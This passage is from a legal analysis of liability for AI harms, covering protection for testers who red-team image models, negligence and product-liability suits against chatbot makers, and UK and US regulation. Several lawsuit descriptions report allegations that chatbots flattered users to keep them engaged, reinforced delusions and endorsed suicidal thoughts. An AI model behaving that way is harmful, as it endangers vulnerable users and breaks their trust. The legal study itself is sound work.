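A European tester may need a minister's permission under national law, although the recital itself does not require it. Two colleagues running the same test in different countries could therefore be in different legal positions. The recital is also clearer for a provider checking its own product than for an academic who wants to compare twenty models.

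Recital 13 covers only CSAM. The gap matters less for intimate images of adults, because testers can use pictures of colleagues who explicitly consent. But these tests don't show whether the model will generate an intimate image of a celebrity whose face it learned in training.

#### The United States: trust in prosecutors

The United States has no federal protection for these testers, and the Seventh Circuit's ruling on private possession at home would hardly help a company. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, wants Congress to act. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could meanwhile promise publicly not to prosecute good-faith testing. It made a similar promise to security researchers in 2022 under the federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw the promise, and private agreements between the department and individual companies would not help anyone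 else.

OpenAI has asked for state and federal protection for testers that would exclude negligent or reckless conduct. The exclusion is sensible, although testers would want to know in advance what a court would call careless. Pfefferkorn said some people in Congress see this protection as help for big technology companies that deserve punishment. That objection is mistaken, since a company could still be liable for ignoring what its tests found.

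Congress has considered narrower protections. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the U.S. Senate has passed, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* describes a bill that would give limited protection to companies that screen their training data. Both bills deal mainly with existing images, whereas testing a model may create new ones.

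### The long campaign for a hacking defence

British security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority, even if the person only wants to find a weakness and report it.

The government opened a review of the Act in May 2021. In its response in February 2023, it said it was open to more legal protection for researchers, according to NCC Group (2023), a security company that had asked for a defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence (CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025)). Two months later the opposition was still proposing a clause to make the government review the need for one (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)).

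In May 2026 the government included reform in its planned National Security Bill, and the CyberUp Campaign, which represents supporters of reform, called this "a genuine turning point", The Record reported. But according to people briefed on the plans, the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without checking that it was real, even though system owners usually want proof before they act.

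The defence would also cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation. About 300 people held it, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the profession, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. They would have to do the testing themselves, and nobody had explained whether they could use an AI agent. Jen Ellis, an adviser to the government, objected that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office replied that it had to balance research against national security and was still refining the proposal.

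Industry groups say that some British companies already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. They also say that Germany, France and the United States, among others, protect researchers better and have reported no difficulty in prosecuting hackers. These groups want the law changed, so their evidence deserves some caution. But informal tolerance is not enough, because a company can't easily get insurance on the strength of an informal assurance. One researcher, for example, says that when he told a senior police officer he had accessed a criminal's network, the officer told him not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

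Model testers could wait just as long for a usable defence, though they have the advantage that Parliament has already given ministers the power to create one.

### Open projects that withdraw

Germany provides an early example of a broad offence driving away an open project. In 2007 the country made it a crime to prepare for hacking by making or supplying a program whose purpose is hacking. Security researchers feared that this covered their ordinary tools. Michael Rossberg, who developed KisMAC, a free program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it that summer and blamed the new law. The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the offence narrowly in 2009, so that it did not cover tools merely because they could be used for crime, but by then KisMAC had changed hands.

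The evidence from AI is less direct. Civitai, the site that hosted most of the celebrity models, blocked British visitors in July 2025 and blamed the burden of the Online Safety Act. That law mainly imposes regulatory duties, so the example does not show what a broad criminal offence would do. The block made abusive models somewhat harder for British users to reach, but it also cut off lawful users.

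It is too early to know whether the UK's new offences have made laboratories withhold models. Any such effect would also be hard to measure, because a university group's decision not to publish leaves no case to count. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues open their study by imagining the arrest of a researcher who has published a model, and admit that this may sound far-fetched. Neither Mithani nor the government's memorandum cites the prosecution of a good-faith tester. The best evidence of harm so far is therefore testers' accounts of work they have avoided.

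### Proving innocence without records

Broad offences often come with a defence that the accused must prove. Proving it is much harder for a hobbyist, who may have nothing but the file, than for a large company that keeps contracts, test results and emails and has lawyers to find them.

Suppose someone downloaded 200 add-on files for an image model two years ago, and one of them is a CSAM generator with a harmless name. Under section 46A, he must prove that he had no reason to suspect what the file was. His best evidence would be the description on the website, but the site has since deleted the page, as the law encourages it to do. Without that description, his defence may fail even if he is telling the truth.

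Prosecutors may never charge the hobbyist unless police already suspect him of something else or a company he has criticised reports him. A person with money and a respectable job will find it easier to convince prosecutors that the file was a mistake. Ashworth's complaint about punishment without proof of fault applies most strongly to people like this hobbyist.

### What governments and child-protection groups reply

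Governments answer that the harm is real and that their offences are narrower than critics fear. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders train models on the likeness of particular children and sell the models for large profits. It cites an anonymous web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, that linked to models of 128 named victims of abuse. Nobody has a good reason to distribute such models, and an offence of distributing them can satisfy all of Husak's limits.

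The foundation has also urged the EU to act on the rise in AI-generated abuse images. That rise is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that an offence must cover general-purpose models or people who test them.

Many child-protection groups want more testing. Thorn calls red teaming one of the most important precautions a developer can take. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing power when ministers announced it in November 2025 but wanted testing to be compulsory. The head of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives American reports of CSAM, wrote a supportive foreword to OpenAI's blueprint. So did two state attorneys general, who added that the blueprint's strength would depend on companies' willingness "to be held accountable".

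Their remaining worry is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn's proposal to protect only a company's employees and contractors would make this harder, but would exclude many independent researchers. The UK's system of requiring permission in advance is more flexible, because an official can check a university group or a small charity as easily as a company's contractor. Someone the police find with CSAM could not invent a research project afterwards as a defence. But if ministers authorise as few model testers as they proposed to protect under the hacking law, most researchers will be no better off.

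## Civil and regulatory duties: dividing them between developers and users

If the laboratory in Case 1 releases its model after tests show that it readily undresses people in photographs, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that anybody there meant to help an abuser. But a civil claimant or a regulator may need to show only that the laboratory did less than the law required.

Civil and regulatory law can apply earlier in the generation chain than criminal law, usually with less risk of injustice. A judge who awards damages imposes a debt, which a company can often insure against, and doesn't publicly declare anyone guilty, so von Hirsch's demand for fair imputation has less force. A regulator can also publish duties in advance, so that a developer can check before release whether it has met them.

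Civil courts can also divide blame by degree, whereas a criminal court must find the accused guilty or not guilty. A civil court might decide that a fake intimate image was 80% the user's fault and 20% the operator's. If the victim lost $100,000, the operator would owe $20,000 in places where each defendant pays only its own share.

These advantages have limits. A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue can hurt a company more than most criminal sentences. "Reasonable care" is as vague in a civil court as in a criminal one, so only specific rules give developers much warning.

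### Negligence and the cost of care

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. The duty is often hard to establish when somebody else did the harm, because courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from crime. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and the court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

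OpenAI relies on the general rule in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360 reports that the company denies it had any duty to warn. If nobody at the company read the gunman's conversations, it had much less reason to act than the psychologist did. The Tumbler Ridge case is closer to the psychologist's because staff had reviewed the attacker's account, although they were not treating a patient and did not think an attack was imminent.

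In civil law, another person's free choice is less of an obstacle to proving causation than it is in criminal law. A hotel that leaves its master key on the front desk can be liable to a guest whose room is robbed, because theft is the risk that made leaving the key there careless. By the same reasoning, a company may still be liable for a user's deliberate abuse if it carelessly made that abuse easy.

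The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Many precautions only reduce a risk, so it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

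In an invented example, a developer supplies an image model to another company, which runs it as a service. Without precautions, users would make 1,000 fake intimate images a year, each causing a loss of $20,000. The table lists the precautions in the order they are applied, on the assumption that each works as well on the images the earlier ones missed as it would on its own.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Images prevented | Loss avoided | Does reasonable care require it? |
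|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator filters requests and results | $2 million | 700 of 1,000 | $14 million | Yes |
| Developer trains the model to refuse | $2 million | 120 of the remaining 300 | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Operator's staff check every request | $10 million | 162 of the remaining 180 | $3.24 million | No |
| A user decides not to make an image | Nothing of value | 1 | $20,000 | Yes |

The developer and the operator should each spend $2 million. That leaves 180 images, and the users who make them are to blame. But what each company should do depends on what the other does. Without the operator's filter, the developer's training would prevent 400 images instead of 120, so it would be worth up to $8 million a year.

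Now suppose the developer releases the weights. There is no operator to run a filter, and half of the abusers remove the refusal training. The training then prevents only 200 images, still enough to justify its cost. The remaining 800 images cause a loss of $16 million, compared with $3.6 million under the hosted service. To decide whether the release itself was careless, a court would have to compare the extra $12.4 million with what lawful users gain from having the weights. That gain is part of B, because lawful users would lose it if the developer withheld the weights.

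The formula is useful for thinking about precautions, but it is a poor way to value humiliation. If a court puts the loss from each image at $70,000 instead of $20,000, checking every request becomes worth its cost. Under the formula, the harm to the 180 remaining victims is also acceptable, and under negligence law they can recover nothing from either company.

### The cheapest avoider and the user with no money

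In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, and a court doesn't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile.

The user in Case 1 seems to be the cheapest avoider, since he would have given up nothing worth protecting by leaving his colleague alone. But the threat of damages deters only people who can pay them and expect to have to. Suppose each victim loses $50,000 and one in 20 identifies and sues the user. A user who can pay in full faces an expected cost of $2,500 per image, while one with only $5,000 in savings faces $250. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

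The victim may also lack a suitable claim. In the United States she might sue for invasion of privacy or for use of her likeness. But CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM*, which reviewed the law up to October 2024, found these remedies underdeveloped and identified many gaps in the accountability of users, developers and distributors.

One solution is to make every responsible defendant liable for the whole loss, and let those who pay recover what they can from the others. The victim in the earlier example would receive $100,000 from the operator, which would have to pursue the user for his $80,000 share. This protects her if the user can't pay, but a company that was 20% to blame may end up paying everything.

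Courts have accepted a similar result where a business failed to guard against a deliberate wrong. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown gunman shot a customer in a shop's car park. Florida's Supreme Court held that the businesses responsible for security there could not reduce their share of the damages by blaming the gunman. If OpenAI owed the university victims a duty, it might have the same difficulty blaming their attacker.

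Developers can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. A university group cannot pay damages for 800 fake images, and hardly any company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. Shavell argued that safety regulation is more useful when those creating a risk could not pay for the harm, because a regulator can require precautions before any harm occurs.

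### Is a chatbot a defective product?

American product liability can go further than negligence, because the seller of a defective product may have to compensate an injured person even if the seller was careful. The difference is smaller for design claims, because many courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which involves weighing costs against risks, as in negligence. The bigger obstacle for claimants has been that these rules cover products, and software companies say they provide a service or publish ideas.

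The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Megan Garcia brought over her teenage son's suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), a federal judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. A claim that the app failed to check users' ages is therefore easier to bring than a claim that a character said something cruel. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts had already reasoned this way about social media.

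The line between content and design is hard to draw for a generative model. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal boy, the harm comes from its words, but its designers decided how it would respond to a boy like him. A claimant who can point to a missing safeguard has the better argument, because she can criticise the design without asking the court to judge every sentence.

The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this theory, including that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The theory matters for developers who supply models to other companies, but it would not easily apply to a laboratory that releases weights and has no part in what others build with them,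 because it depends on the supplier's involvement in the finished product.

The judge dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress and let the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). But the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and no jury heard it. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not immediately available.

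Opponents of strict liability think it could do more harm than good. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) includes the argument that courts cannot know enough to weigh its full consequences, and that it may discourage systems whose benefits are real but largely unseen. This concern is serious because a person whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue, and so never appears in court. But it is a stronger argument against making companies pay for every death connected with a chatbot than against making them pay for deaths that a known, affordable safeguard would have prevented.

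The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, a description that fits the adapter in Case 1. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist adapter might not be liable under it. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, and humiliation alone may not qualify.

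### The suits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege the company already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this is strong evidence of carelessness, because adapting an existing safeguard is likely to cost much less than inventing one. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a description of safeguards it hoped to improve.

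In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge coordinated the Raine suit with similar ones. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods of self-harm. Coordination saves time and avoids conflicting rulings but does not decide whether the claims are valid. More suits followed in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, which Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaign group representing the claimants, blames on OpenAI's negligence.

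Liability may depend heavily on who was hurt, as two suits over the same tragedy show. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, and a federal one concerns his suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Soelberg used the product, so his estate can argue that it failed its own customer. Adams took no part in the conversation, like the victims in Case 2, and those suing over her death have to address her son's choice to kill her. In April the federal judge refused to halt the suicide case in favour of the state one, but his ruling concerned the overlap between them, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026).

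A civil court can also act before anyone proves fault. A woman who feared her ex-boyfriend sued OpenAI, saying that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge could not order the same of a developer whose model was running on the man's own laptop, because the developer would have no account to block and no logs to hand over.

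Free speech remains a possible defence to all these claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes an opponent of such suits who fears that juries will punish creators for what a tiny fraction of their audience does. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replies in the article that output does not automatically get constitutional protection even if it counts as speech. If she is right, courts will have to decide which output to protect, and because *Garcia* settled, they will have no appeal ruling from that case to guide them.

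### The states' suits over safety claims

State attorneys general have mostly avoided these problems by suing over what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that the company promised safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. The states also complain about the collection of children's data and models that flatter users to keep them engaged. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

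OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida's earlier suit alleges gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability as well as deception, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed the Florida case as undecided in late September.

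In a deception claim, the state can focus on what a company said and what it knew at the time, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. But these claims punish misleading promises more directly than unsafe products. A company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, and a laboratory that published dangerous weights with an honest warning might not have deceived anyone.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

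California, New York and Illinois have instead imposed duties on the largest developers that apply before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

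Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are valuable because they check whether a company does what it said it would do in its published framework. In a later lawsuit, they also give the court better evidence of the company's precautions than the company's own account.

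These laws would do little in either running case. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A fake picture of one colleague and an attack that kills two people both fall far below that threshold. The laws also apply to only a few very large developers, whereas the adapter in Case 1 may be one person with a good graphics card. A high threshold is sensible for expensive duties, but it leaves more common harms to other laws.

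### Britain's chatbot power and the offence that Parliament dropped

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to have systems that protect users from illegal content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it does not generate pornography. The chatbot in Case 2 could meet all three conditions.

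Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap with regulations, which Parliament must approve. Ministers could require AI services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal output, and to report CSAM. They could also give Ofcom power to investigate companies and fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. The power has existed since April 2026, but it imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers use it. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

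Two law firms, Wiggin and Clyde & Co (*The Crime and Policing Act 2026*), say the Act also creates an offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. They appear to be describing a proposal that Parliament dropped. The House of Lords approved it on 18 March (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026), but MPs rejected it in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on it (UK Parliament). The Act's provisions on AI services contain the power and the reporting duty, but no such offence. A chatbot made to generate CSAM or fake intimate images can still come under the separate offences on abusive generators.

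Baroness Kidron proposed the chatbot offence, and her proposals would also have covered supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. She complained that the government's "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Hansard). In the final debate, Lord Hanson replied for the government that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable method (Hansard). Kidron objected that the planned regulations included no means of enforcement or redress.

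However, section 248 allows enforcement by Ofcom, and ministers could use it to require companies to handle complaints. It does not mention compensation for families, but an offence would not necessarily have provided that either, and it would have carried the risks of any broadly defined crime. The more convincing criticism is that the power is too broad, since ministers can use it to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objects to using such wide powers for this purpose.

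The power is also aimed at hosted models, since its definition of an AI service covers internet services that can generate content. A website that only offers weights for download doesn't generate anything, and a model on a private laptop is not an internet service. Ministers would probably need other legislation to require that open models be tested before release.

### Shielding developers who meet a standard

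Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for safety measures. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and would lose protection for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. This division is reasonable where a trained person checks the output. The Act would not help the developer in Case 1 or Case 2, because neither user is a professional serving a client.

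An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence if a private body, approved by the state, had certified their model. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, offered stronger protection on easier conditions. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that caused such a disaster through carelessness would therefore have owed the victims nothing, even if its published precautions were poor.

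Shielding developers from liability when they comply with a safety standard can be fair if the standard is demanding and somebody independent checks compliance. The shield gives developers certainty and a reason to test. But standards in this field quickly become outdated, and a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Under a safer shield, courts would therefore presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let a claimant prove that it ignored a known fault.

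How long the liability shield lasts should also depend on whether the model is open or hosted. The developer of an open model needs to know on the day of release whether its precautions are good enough, but the operator of a hosted model should lose protection if it learns of a serious fault and doesn't fix it.

### Developers or users

The best reason to place duties on developers is that one improvement to a hosted model protects everyone its users might target, while punishing one user stops only that user. A developer that releases its model's weights has this advantage only until the release.

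Developers also know things that users do not, such as how often a safeguard failed in testing, but a user who intends harm knows who the target is. An operator may learn both if it reads the conversations. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot read them, so its duties should depend on its test results and on general evidence of misuse.

The argument from profit is that a business should pay for the harm its product does as a cost of selling it. In the hosted example, the remaining loss of $3.6 million would be 60 cents a year for each of six million paying customers. Spreading the loss this way is much kinder than leaving it with 180 victims. But a university group that gives its weights away has no customers to share the loss with. A company that releases a model to attract business is better able to pay, and so is an adapter who sells access to a tuned version.

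The argument for user liability starts with intent. The user in Case 1 chose his victim, and a safeguard failure does not excuse him, whether he used a hosted service or an open model. The argument is much weaker when the user did not intend the harmful output. It fails when the user is the person who died, since a suicidal teenager who used a chatbot can hardly be treated as the wrongdoer.

How far a developer or operator can rely on the user's free choice also depends on the user. The developer of an open model can fairly argue that an adult who removed its safeguards took responsibility for what he does with it. The operator of a chatbot that flatters a delusional man for months can make that argument much less easily, because the claim against it is that the chatbot helped to distort his judgment.

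The case for protecting innovation by making users liable is strongest for open models, because the only fully effective precaution may be not to publish them. A hosted service can use a filter costing $2 million that leaves nearly all lawful uses intact. But if developers of open models owe nothing beyond careful testing, the colleague may be able to sue only a user with no savings, someone who adapted the model under a false name, and whichever website kept the model online.
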